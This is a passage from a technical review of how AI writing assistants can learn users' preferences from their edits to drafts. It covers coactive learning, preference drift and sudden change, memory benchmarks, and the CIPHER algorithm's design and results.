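People can also look inconsistent because they know something the system does not. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the next change a user would request, given the conversation so far. The test set contained 1,136 requests from real chatbot conversations, and each model had five guesses per request. A language model judged whether a guess matched the real request, and whether the real request introduced information absent from the conversation.

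The best predictor, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched 47% of all requests, including 57% of those that added no new information and 18% of those that did. These figures imply that about a quarter of the requests added new information (0.74 × 57% + 0.26 × 18% ≈ 47%). In one case, after the assistant polished an email asking for a training session, the user asked it to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting. No predictor could have anticipated this from a record of the user's taste, although the user's calendar might have helped.

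A quarter is an uncertain estimate of how many requests can't be predicted from a user's history. The predictors saw only the current conversation, so a constraint that the user imposes every week would still have counted as new. The best predictor also missed 43% of the other requests, and a record of past preferences might have helped with some of them. The data came from written requests, most often about code, and people who edit a draft themselves may add new facts more or less often.

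In the supplier example, the flood at Martin's warehouse is information of this kind. It gives the manager a sensible reason to delete the pleasantry, but someone who saw only the manager's edits might attribute the deletion to noise.

### Why a change of mind need not be an error

A writer can also change course without learning any new facts. Hayes and Flower observed that writing may modify the writer's goals, which fits the theory they published the following year. As Baumler and colleagues summarise it, writers move repeatedly between planning what to say, putting it into words and reviewing the result. Reading a draft can therefore send a writer back to planning. The manager who cooled towards Martin on reading the draft was not mistaken before or after reading it.

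People sometimes revise text to see another possibility. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, examined how chatbot users rewrite their story prompts. They reconstructed 24,291 trees of revisions by linking each prompt to the most similar earlier one. Users developed one version, then returned to an older one and took it in a new direction. A user who replaces "Canadian Sitcom" with "Korean Family Drama" may well want to read both stories, so it would be wrong to treat the edit as a rejection of sitcoms. However, these users were revising prompts rather than drafts, and people inventing stories for themselves probably explore more than people writing to suppliers.

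Goals also change between sessions. When Balepur and colleagues asked participants to repeat their choices, some said their answers differed because they now wanted something else from the report. The F1 score of 0.672 therefore reflects both arbitrary variation and deliberate changes, and a learner that treated every difference as noise would miss the deliberate changes.

A person's writing itself may drift over longer periods. *WASP* (2026) reports that a language model predicted users' new texts better from their recent writing than from their older writing. Recent texts were also better predictors than a stranger's texts, and a user's oldest texts retained about half of that advantage in one dataset but only about 7% in the other. Some of this decline may reflect changes of subject, since the comparison does not isolate style.

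Users may have no settled preference before they have to choose. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences while making a choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested a related effect with 50 people who chose the better of two AI responses. In four trials per person, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labelled it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of the 200 trials. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the response they had rejected as "specific and accurate".

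This is only weak evidence about the manager. Wu's participants judged unfamiliar texts in which they had no stake, and they could no longer see the two responses side by side. Some of the justifications still matched the original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches. Someone who has deleted the same pleasantry for years may have a much firmer view. The result casts more doubt on asking users why they made an edit, because people can give a confident reason that fits the text in front of them but did not cause their choice.

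Wu also describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Similarly, a user who cuts the last sentence of every draft may be reacting to its position, and a learner that looked only at repetition could wrongly infer that the user dislikes what those sentences say.

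## What can many edits identify, and what if the preference changes?

Suppose for now that the manager's preferences never change. Some edits will still be careless, and many will fix only part of what the manager dislikes. Whether the learner can use a long record of such edits to produce the right drafts depends on the kind of mistakes the manager makes and on what the learner assumes about those mistakes.

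### Edits that only partly improve the draft

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies what it calls *coactive learning*, in which a system shows a user an imperfect result, such as a search ranking or a machine translation, and gets back a better one. The user doesn't have to return the best possible version. A manager who deletes the pleasantry but leaves a clumsy sentence further down has still given useful feedback.

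Their model gives each text y a utility U(x, y), which measures how good the text is for this user in context x. The learner never sees these values. If y* is the best text for the context, the *regret* of a draft y is U(x, y*) − U(x, y), the amount by which it falls short. The user's edit produces y′, and the edit is *α-informative* if

U(x, y′) − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)] − ξ.

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the shortfall that the user's edits normally remove. The *slack* ξ is how far a particular edit falls below that standard. Suppose the draft is worth 4, the best text is worth 10, and α is 0.5. An edit that raises the draft to 7 or more has no slack. An edit that raises it only to 6 has a slack of 1, and one that lowers it to 3 has a slack of 4.

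Shivaswamy and Joachims' algorithm describes each text by numerical features, such as its length or whether it opens with a pleasantry, and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of them. It starts with every weight at zero and always offers the text with the highest score. After each edit, it adds the features of the edited text to the weights and subtracts those of the draft. If the manager deletes a pleasantry, the weight on pleasantries falls by one. Over T rounds, the algorithm guarantees that

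average regret ≤ (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T),

where R is the greatest possible length of a feature vector and ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's true vector of weights. The term with √T shrinks as edits accumulate, and four times as many edits halve it. The slack term is the average slack divided by α, and more data does nothing to reduce it. If every edit is α-informative without slack, average regret therefore goes to zero, even if each edit fixes only a tenth of what is wrong. If the user keeps making bad edits, the guarantee stops at a floor.

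Failing to edit does much less harm than editing wrongly. A weaker version of the condition, which supports the same bound on expected regret, requires edits to improve the draft only on average. Suppose leaving out the pleasantry is worth one unit to the manager, who deletes it nine times in ten. The average improvement is 0.9 units, so α is 0.9, and the missed deletions slow the learning but add no slack. Now suppose the manager also spoils one good draft in twenty by adding a pleasantry they don't want. Once most drafts are good, the average slack is about 0.05, so the bound can't fall below 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.06 units per email.

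Slack also covers cases where the user is consistent but the learner's features are too crude. In one of Shivaswamy and Joachims' tests, simulated users reordered search results according to relevance labels that no weighted sum of the features could reproduce exactly. Regret settled above zero, as the bound allows. An assistant with a single feature for pleasantries would have the same problem with a manager who is brisk with suppliers and warm with clients, because no single weight suits both. Adding a feature for "pleasantry in an email to a supplier" would remove the slack without any change in the manager's behaviour.

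Adding features can slow learning, though. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Their proof uses a user who gives perfect feedback every time, in contexts that share no features, so nothing the learner learns in one round helps in the next. An assistant that treats each recipient as unrelated to the others would have much the same problem.

It is less clear how well real people satisfy the condition. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested this on records of 16 students using a search engine. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list, then used other people's relevance judgements to compare the new ranking with the original. The new ranking was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%, and in most of the rest it was unchanged. That is encouraging for clicks, but people agree more about whether a web page answers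 a question than about how an email should open.

### Three ways to train on the same edits

Misra and colleagues make a different assumption, about how often a user would make an edit compared with its reverse. They write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user who receives draft y in context x turns it into y′. They also define an ideal policy, π*, which gives the probability with which an ideal assistant would write each text. It keeps expected edit cost low without straying too far from the original language model, and a constant β sets how strongly the original model holds it back. Their *balance equation* is

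q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x).

If two emails differ only in the pleasantry, and the ideal assistant would send the version without it nine times as often, the manager must be nine times as likely to delete the pleasantry when it is there as to add it when it is missing. Only the ratio matters, so the equation holds for a diligent manager who deletes it with probability 0.9 and adds it with probability 0.1, and also for a busy one with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01.

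From this, Misra and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model of choice, published in 1952. In this model, each option has a score, and the chance that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose the log contains a pair of texts, y and y′. Under the balance equation, the probability that y was the draft and y′ the edited version is σ([c(x, y) − c(x, y′)] / β), where c is the expected edit cost of a text and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. (The formula in the paper leaves out β, but β follows from their definition of π*.) Standard methods for training language models on people's choices assume the Bradley–Terry model, so the result justifies using them on edits.

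Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has a probability of at least γ of turning any draft into the best text in a single edit. They then compare three ways of training.

| What the model learns from | What the guarantee requires | When it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| The edited texts, as examples to imitate | A high γ | Users fix only part of each draft |
| Before-and-after pairs, as choices | The balance equation, and pairs that cover the relevant differences | The drafts rarely differ in the ways that matter |
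| The edit cost, as a penalty | A simple cost function, and drafts that sometimes resemble the ideal | Costs are complicated, or good texts never appear |

A model that perfectly imitates the edited texts stays as far from the ideal as they are, however many examples it sees. If γ is 0.9, the edited texts retain at most a tenth of the drafts' original distance from the ideal, but if γ is 0.1 they may retain nine tenths. Training on pairs avoids this limit, because a pair shows only which way the user was moving. But the pairs must be informative about the choice at hand. If every draft contained a pleasantry and none was ever removed, no number of pairs would reveal the manager's view of pleasantries. Training on cost does not rely on the balance equation, but the version that Misra and colleagues analysed is impractical to compute, and they did not run it.

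The experiments used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails edited by a simulated user. In some runs the user fixed everything in each training draft, and in others only a random part. The test user always fixed everything. The table gives average edit distance as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
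|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The theory explains why imitating partly edited summaries helped so little, and why partial edits hardly affected training on pairs for emails. It doesn't explain why training on pairs from fully edited summaries left the model worse than no training. Models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues trimmed the repeated text before measuring, but the repetition suggests that the training was unstable. Training on both signals at once worked very well for summaries but didn't help with partly edited emails.

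Since no method was best everywhere, Misra and colleagues also let the system choose among the trained models while in use. A *bandit* algorithm tries each model once, then picks the one whose drafts have needed the least editing on average, after subtracting an allowance that is larger for models it has seldom tried. The allowance keeps one unlucky draft from ruling a model out for good. Across the four settings, the bandit's largest shortfall from the best method was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for training on both signals, 0.58 for edited texts alone and 0.87 for pairs alone. Its advantage over training on both signals is negligible here and still small (0.086 against 0.096) with a different language model as the test user. But unlike a trained model, the bandit can respond if the user edits differently from the people whose edits the assistant learned from.

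### What a single editing distribution leaves out

Misra and colleagues describe all editing with a single fixed distribution, q. The data can come from one person or many, but pooling people with opposite tastes can produce an assistant that suits none of them. Suppose half of a company's staff delete pleasantries with probability 0.9 and add them with probability 0.1, and the other half do the reverse. In the pooled log, both probabilities are 0.5. The balance equation still holds, but the ideal assistant it implies opens half its emails with a pleasantry, regardless of which employee is writing.

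One manager whose taste reversed halfway through the log would produce the same pooled figures, as would one who edits on a whim. More data would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise in all three cases but would not distinguish them. Labelling each edit with its author would show whether more than one manager made the edits, and dating them would help distinguish a manager whose taste changed from one who is erratic.

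The balance equation also assumes that users find it equally easy to make a change and to reverse it, but deleting a sentence takes less effort than writing one. A manager with no view about pleasantries might delete one from a draft 10% of the time and add one only 2% of the time. The equation would then give a five-to-one preference for leaving pleasantries out, and further edits would only increase the learner's confidence in that result.

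### Preferences and systematic mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is quite general. They split the explanation of a person's behaviour into a *reward function*, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which is how the person gets from wants to actions. The planner includes every bias, habit and lapse. The learner observes only the behaviour that the two produce together.

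Their basic result is that any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Consider three explanations of a manager who deletes every pleasantry:

- The manager dislikes pleasantries and edits competently.
- The manager doesn't care how emails read and deletes the first sentence out of habit.
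- The manager likes pleasantries and reliably does the opposite of what they want.

All three predict the same edits in every email to every recipient. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe. This ambiguity differs from the one between a lasting and a context-specific preference, which an email to a client can resolve.

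Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude the third explanation, absurd as it is, by preferring simpler explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. A program for "this person wants to do exactly what they do" is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of someone's tastes, haste and forgetfulness needs a longer one. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns any realistic account into one with the opposite preferences, and adds almost nothing to the length. This argument is less rigorous than the basic result, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one.

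They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that observation alone cannot supply. Both theories above make such assumptions. In coactive learning, a user who always did the opposite of what they wanted would need a lot of slack, so assuming little slack rules that user out. The balance equation goes further and rules out differences in effort. Another common assumption is that people choose better options more often and otherwise err at random. This assumption fails when an error is systematic, because the learner takes each repetition as further evidence of a preference.

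Such assumptions can be sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people judge each other to be irrational all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. For example, a developer who assumes that managers seldom delete sentences they like will usually be right.

The assistant's purpose also matters. If it only has to predict whether the manager will delete the pleasantry, habit and dislike predict a deletion equally well. The distinction becomes important when the text that needs the fewest edits isn't the one the user would be happiest with. Suppose the manager reads the first paragraph of each draft carefully and skims the rest. Improving the later paragraphs wouldn't help an assistant that minimizes edit distance, and a longer record of untouched endings would appear to confirm that they were fine.

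### How much should a new edit count if preferences drift?

So far the user's preferences have stayed the same, so old edits have been as informative as new ones. If preferences drift, old edits gradually become misleading. But a learner that relies only on the latest edits will be thrown off by noise.

The standard way to balance these errors is to assume that the preference takes a small random step between edits and that each edit reflects it with some random error. This works best for a quantity, such as how long the manager likes emails to be. The ratio r is the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the errors, so it is larger when a user's tastes change faster or their edits reflect those tastes more precisely.

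For this model, the best method of updating an estimate is the *Kalman filter*, which moves the estimate a fraction K of the way towards each new observation. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the two conditions that hold in the long run: K = P / (P + 1) and P = K + r. Here P is the learner's uncertainty just before the next edit, as a multiple of the noise variance. Substituting one into the other gives K² + rK − r = 0, so

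K = (−r + √(r² + 4r)) / 2.

| r | Weight on a new edit | Consistent edits needed to move at least halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.1% | 22 |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 3 |
| 1 | 62% | 1 |

If the assistant believes that the manager likes emails of about 120 words, and the manager cuts one to 80, the new estimate depends on r. It is 116 words when r is 0.01 and 95 when r is 1, so the same edit can change the estimate much more for one user than for another.

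These are long-run weights, and early edits count for more. A learner that starts with no idea of the user's preference should give the first edit full weight. With r at 0.01, the second edit then gets 50% and the tenth still gets 13%. A learner that knows about other users should give the first edit less weight. If the spread of tastes across users is as large as the noise in one edit, the first edit gets 50%.

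With the weight K fixed, an old edit's influence fades exponentially. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) gives the time it takes to fall by about 63% as −Δt / ln(1 − K), where Δt is the interval between observations. When K is 9.5%, this takes ten edits, or ten days for someone who writes one relevant email a day and ten weeks for someone who writes one a week. If tastes drift with calendar time, the weekly writer's preference has seven times as long to change between edits, so r should be 0.07 instead of 0.01 and K should be 23% instead of 9.5%.

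Many systems apply one rate of forgetting to everyone. The table shows how much this increases the error under this model. Each figure is the variance of the error in the learner's estimate before the next edit, divided by the lowest variance achievable for that user.

| Weight used for everyone | Steady user (r = 0.01) | Changeable user (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 27% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
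| 62% | 4.4 | 1.0 |

A compromise limits the harm but suits neither user. The same is true for one person's different habits. Someone may have used the same date format for twenty years while their taste in greetings changes from month to month.

The learner could estimate r for each user instead. This is difficult at first because drift and noise both make edits vary. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* describes a learner that estimates both at once, giving new observations more weight when it detects faster change and less when it detects more noise. Two edits reveal very little about how much of the variation is drift. The variance of the difference between them is 2.01 times the noise variance for the steady user and 3 times for the changeable one, and the learner doesn't initially know the noise variance. After 25 edits, the changeable user's preference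 will typically have drifted by five times the typical error in one edit, and the steady user's by half that error. An assistant can therefore learn how changeable a regular user is, but it has to guess for a new one.

### Sudden changes

Preferences can also change all at once. Suppose the manager moves to a new job where everyone writes curt emails. Edits from before the move immediately become misleading, while later ones are fully relevant. A fixed weight works poorly here. At 9.5%, the assistant needs seven consistent edits to get halfway to the new preference and 23 to get nine tenths of the way. At 62%, it would adapt much faster, but it would have overreacted to every slip in the months before the change.

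A learner that expects sudden changes can instead track the probability that one has happened. Suppose the manager used to keep the pleasantry, deleting it by accident or on a whim in one email in ten, but would delete it in nine emails in ten after a change, and that there is a 1% chance of a change before each email. One deletion raises the probability of a change to 8%, a second in a row to 48%, and a third to 89%. This learner would ignore a single deletion and drop the pleasantry after three, whereas a learner with a fixed weight of 9.5% would have moved its estimate only 26% of the way by then.

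Three deletions in emails to Martin during the week of the flood would also lead to 89%, although they share one passing cause.

A new preference for more text is harder to detect, because a manager who comes to like pleasantries has to type them in and might bother to do so in only one email in five.

The bandit that Misra and colleagues use to choose among models would also be slow to respond, because it averages the edits each model's drafts have needed over all past rounds. Suppose the manager has made an average of 2 edits per email to one model's drafts over 200 emails, but makes 10 per email after the preference changes, while another model averages 4. Ignoring the allowance for uncertainty, the first model's average would not rise above 4 until the 67th email after the change.

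The difference between drift and sudden change may matter less if the learner can adjust how much weight it gives each new edit. According to *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, learners designed for smooth drift still detect more change when a preference reverses often, and they raise their weights in response. But they adapt to how often reversals happen, so a single reversal after a year without any gives them little to adapt to.

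Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, studied how often people's preferences change suddenly, following 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated everyday preferences, such as food, planning and work style, on a seven-point scale. They also named six preferences that an upcoming event in their lives might affect, and rated those again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Some of these ratings might have moved without the event, because people are not perfectly consistent when they rate things twice, so the true effect of events is probably smaller. The study did not look at edits, but a change of job could plausibly affect how someone writes as well as how they plan.

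Jiang and colleagues sorted 1,554 sustained interests from social-media histories by how they changed over about a month. People kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% were fading, 8% were growing and about 1% were short bursts. A learner that assumed every interest would persist would usually be right, but would be wrong about the fading ones. Interests depend on what is happening in someone's life, so habits such as a preferred greeting may well be more stable.

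### Do current systems stop using old preferences?

Researchers published several tests of this in 2026. None of the tests below shows a system how a user edited its drafts, but they do test the kind of system an assistant would use to store and apply what it learns from edits.

Li and colleagues generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. When a user's preference changed, the user mentioned the life event behind the change but didn't announce the new preference. For example, one user who liked Socratic discussion became a chief executive and then preferred direct frameworks. Models had to choose which of five responses suited the user now. One of the five usually reflected the old preference. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate of the 25 models, at 52.8%.

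That score reflects the difficulty of the whole test more than how models handle change, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversations. Accuracy averaged only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. When models erred on a changed preference, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. This tendency is modest but real, since all 25 models exceeded 25%.

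In a smaller test, the same researchers gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full six months. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 and 11 points. So much of the difficulty was in recognizing that an event had changed the preference, rather than in finding the right conversation. People could usually recognize the change. On a sample of 60 questions, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference 87% of the time, although they saw only the conversation about the event and already knew the old preference.

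Using a standard keyword search to find relevant passages in the history lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event slightly less often than random selection would have, because someone describing a promotion doesn't mention how they like to discuss philosophy. Similarly, an assistant that looks up past edits about greetings would miss the message in which the manager mentions a new job.

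More evidence of the new preference did not reliably help either. Li and colleagues had three language models each write a set of conversations. In two of those sets, the tested models did worse when the new preference appeared more often than the old one. A learner that gave recent evidence more weight, as in the drift model, should have done better in those cases.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether systems stopped using short-term interests, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car, once they had expired. The results depended heavily on how a system stored the user's history. GPT-5.5 scored about 80% when it kept a written profile and revised it over time, but it still relied on an expired interest in 26% of its answers. With Mem0, a commercial tool that stores separate dated facts and retrieves those most similar to the request, the same model scored 57% and relied on expired interests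 in 51% of its answers. Agents that searched the raw history relied on them in 37% to 40%. A fact about a cruise is just as similar to a question about travel after the cruise is over, so a system that goes by similarity alone has no basis for dropping it.

A system can know that information is out of date and still act on it. *STALE* (2026), a set of 400 scenarios about memories that later events invalidate, separates three abilities: recognizing that old information no longer holds, resisting a question that assumes it does, and acting on the new situation without a reminder. An assistant might correctly answer "no" when asked whether the manager still works in purchasing, then draft the next email in the style it learned for suppliers.

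The scores themselves are also open to some doubt, because language models often assign them. In Jiang and colleagues' test, a model judged whether each answer relied on an outdated interest. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) examined how well models do this kind of judging. In its example, a user who had insisted on online-only options later says that a mix of online and in-person options would be better, but the assistant keeps recommending online ones. Judges saw the full conversation and had to decide whether the response used the user's information properly.

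| Judge | Caught use of outdated information | Wrongly faulted good responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 11% |
| GLM-5 | 74% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 3% |

The first column is based on only about 30 responses, and the second covers good responses of every kind. Liu and colleagues also had two people judge a sample of 100 scenarios. In the broader category that includes outdated information, the people caught 81% of errors on average, and the models caught 29% to 71%.

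Errors of this size would make systems look more alike than they are. If two assistants relied on outdated preferences in 25% and 50% of their answers, a judge with DeepSeek-V3.2's error rates would flag about 28% and 44%, assuming all its false alarms were classified as outdated information. Jiang and colleagues used a different judge, whose error rates may be higher or lower, but the true gap between a revised profile and Mem0 could well be larger than the one they found.

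## How does a language model turn an edit into a stated preference?

The supplier example assumed that the assistant knows what the manager disliked about the deleted sentence, but the assistant sees only that eight tokens are gone. The manager may have wanted a shorter email, a less formal one, one with no opening pleasantry, or one with a different pleasantry. This uncertainty is separate from uncertainty about how long the preference will last. A lasting dislike of all pleasantries and a lasting dislike of one worn-out phrase produce the same first edit, but they call for different drafts every day.

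### Four descriptions of one deletion

Suppose the manager next needs to confirm a meeting with Anna, a client. Without learning, the assistant would write: "Dear Anna, I hope this email finds you well. Could you confirm that Thursday at 10 still suits you? I look forward to hearing from you."

| Stored description | Next draft |
|---|---|
| "Shorter emails" | Dear Anna, Does Thursday at 10 still suit you? |
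| "Less formal" | Hi Anna, Hope you're well! Does Thursday at 10 still work? Speak soon. |
| "No opening pleasantries" | Dear Anna, Could you confirm that Thursday at 10 still suits you? I look forward to hearing from you. |
| "Not this phrase" | Dear Anna, I trust you are well. Could you confirm that Thursday at 10 still suits you? I look forward to hearing from you. |

The first draft drops a closing line that the manager has never objected to. The second changes the greeting, although the manager left "Dear Martin" alone. Someone who wanted a less formal email would probably have changed "Dear" to "Hi" as well, but this is only weak evidence against "less formal" because people often fix only part of a draft. Cutting a friendly sentence could equally mean that the manager wants to sound more businesslike.

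### How CIPHER writes and stores a description

CIPHER, the algorithm that Gao and colleagues built for this setting, has a language model choose the description. Each round goes as follows.

1. CIPHER converts the new context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the *k* past contexts with the most similar lists. Gao and colleagues tried *k* = 1 and *k* = 5.
2. If *k* is more than 1, the language model merges the descriptions stored with those contexts into one short phrase.
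3. The model writes a draft, with the merged description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER measures the edit distance.
5. If the distance is above a set tolerance, the model writes a description that explains the edit. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it used for the draft.
6. CIPHER stores the description alongside the numbers for the context.

In step 5, the model receives the draft and the edited version, with instructions to state "this user's generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting". The answer must be a short phrase and include only preferences that are "widely used". This wording favours answers like "concise and direct" over ones like "not this phrase", and gives the model no obvious way to attribute the edit to the occasion. The prompt also omits the original request, so even if the manager had mentioned Martin's flood there, the model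 would still have to explain the deletion as a matter of style.

CIPHER stores the explanation immediately, without testing whether it predicts another edit or will still hold next week. When the model later merges stored descriptions, its prompt describes them as preferences "successfully being used" for similar documents. This is false for a description the model has just inferred from an edit, because it hasn't been used in any draft yet. CIPHER also stores the description without the draft or the edited text, so if the model wrote "concise" when "no opening pleasantries" would have been right, the memory lacks the evidence needed to correct it.

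The rule for small edits has a sensible purpose. A model asked to explain an unchanged draft tends to report that the user has no preference, which would be wrong if the draft was good because it followed one. But under this rule, CIPHER treats acceptance as confirmation of the whole description. Suppose the manager's deletion leads CIPHER to store "shorter emails", and the manager sends the next four drafts unchanged because they are good enough. CIPHER's memory then holds five "shorter emails" entries, although only one comes from an edit. If the next edit contradicts them, the new description will be outnumbered four to one when CIPHER merges its five closest matches.

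The tolerance matters too. If it were ten tokens, CIPHER would count the manager's eight-token deletion as approval of the draft.

### What CIPHER achieved in 2024

Gao and colleagues ran each method for 200 rounds on each of two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes, and repeated this with three random seeds. GPT-4 played both the user and the assistant that wrote the drafts, but the assistant was not told the type of source document, which determined the user's preferences. The table gives the average total edit distance and how often the assistant's description was closer in meaning to the right preference than to those for other document types. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails.

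| Method | Summaries: edit cost | Right preference | Emails: edit cost | Right preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
| One preference, learned from the first five edits | 65,218 | 22% | 24,562 | 26% |
| One preference, updated every round | 57,915 | 23% | 26,852 | 24% |
| Five similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | – | 32,405 | – |
| CIPHER, merging five descriptions | 32,974 | 48% | 10,058 | 47% |
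| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 100% | 1,851 | 100% |

CIPHER closed 37% of the gap between no learning and the true preference on summaries, and 72% on emails. (The table uses the language model MPNET to compare contexts. A version that used another model, BERT, cut the email cost further, to 8,391, but identified the right preference only 36% of the time.)

On summaries, the two learners that assumed one preference for every context did worse than no learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that a stated preference pushes the model towards one style much harder than its defaults do, so the user has more to undo when the preference is wrong. The result is clearer for the learner that updated every round. The amount of editing the other learner required varied so much between seeds, with a standard deviation of 17,466, that three runs are too few to estimate its average well. On emails both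 learners beat no learning, perhaps because the four email preferences were more alike. The summary preferences were too varied for a compromise to suit any of them, ranging from bedtime-story prose to bullet points.

The large fall in email edits is hard to attribute to this version of CIPHER finding the relevant past emails. On emails, only about 25% of the past contexts it retrieved came from the right type of document, which is what picking at random from four types would achieve, compared with 76% on summaries. Random retrieval would also leave the assistant's descriptions at chance, yet 47% of them matched the right preference.

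Gao and colleagues read through the failures on summaries and found that most arose when the model explained a single edit. The explanation was usually incomplete. For instance, the model often missed that the user wanted second-person narration, even when the edits showed it clearly. Merging the retrieved descriptions lost more detail. If some mentioned "second-person narrative" and others just "narrative", the merged version often left out the second person.

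Wrong details could also persist. For summaries of research papers, the simulated user wanted simple, tweet-like text with emojis. The descriptions that Gao and colleagues sampled from rounds 20, 111 and 193 all mention bullet points, which the user wanted only for Wikipedia articles. There are too few samples to show how common such errors were, but the algorithm doesn't check for them.

Two small tests involved people. In one, a majority of the seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those written from past edits in 11 of 15 pairs. In the other, three people edited 20 summaries to fit preferences that the researchers had assigned. They changed 40% of CIPHER's summaries, and still changed 23% of those written by an assistant that had been given the true preference.

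### Later tests of the same idea

Misra and colleagues reused both tasks for their training experiments but did not run CIPHER. One of their failures shows that feature ambiguity arises even when preferences aren't put into words. For a user who wanted an inquisitive tone, foreshadowing and emojis, their trained model produced a question-and-answer summary without emojis. Questions are inquisitive in a sense, but the format belonged to a different type of document. With CIPHER, the user could at least read the stored description and correct it.

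Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. They rebuilt CIPHER with four language models and tested it on new versions of the two tasks. The simulated user wrote each text independently instead of editing the assistant's draft, and the assistant knew the type of document. A language model then scored how clearly each of the assistant's texts showed the user's true preferences, from −2 (contradicts them) to +2 (clearly shows them). The last column of the table puts these scores on a scale from no preference to the true one.

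| What guided the draft | Score | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER | 0.14 | 40% |
| CIPHER's method with rewritten prompts | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| The user's past texts as examples | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE and examples together | 1.49 | 88% |
| True preferences | 1.83 | 100% |

CIPHER again did much better than no learning. But examples, which had done worse than CIPHER in the 2024 tests, now did much better than it. The two results don't strictly conflict, since a complete text in the user's own style reveals more than a correction to somebody else's draft. But they mean that the 2024 experiment can't establish that descriptions generally work better than examples.

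Rewriting the prompts raised CIPHER's share of the possible gain by 21 percentage points. PROSE's distinguishing steps, repeatedly refining each description and checking it against earlier texts, added another 12 points. How a developer phrases the request for an explanation can therefore matter more than the rest of the algorithm. The order of the inferred preferences also affected performance, which fell by 11% on average when Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues sorted them by length before combining them.

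The models also made the opposite mistake to CIPHER's generalities by describing preferences too narrowly. When a user wanted texts "in the style of a tweet", the models tended to list features such as "use emojis for emphasis" and particular hashtags, without identifying the overall style. An assistant could follow that list and still write three paragraphs with emojis instead of a tweet. Examples worked better for such overall formats, while descriptions worked better for tone, such as being sharply critical.

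Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also criticize the original benchmark, which affects how to interpret CIPHER's scores. Four of the five summary preferences included "short", "brief" or "concise", so a learner could be partly right about a document even after confusing it with another type. The accuracy measure checks only which preference a description resembles most, so a description that captures one part of five can count as correct. The simulated user first made a yes-or-no judgement of the draft, which cannot distinguish a draft that meets 65% of the preferences from one that meets them all. This especially affects CIPHER, because it stores the description behind every accepted draft as though the user had confirmed it.

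### Attributing an edit to one feature

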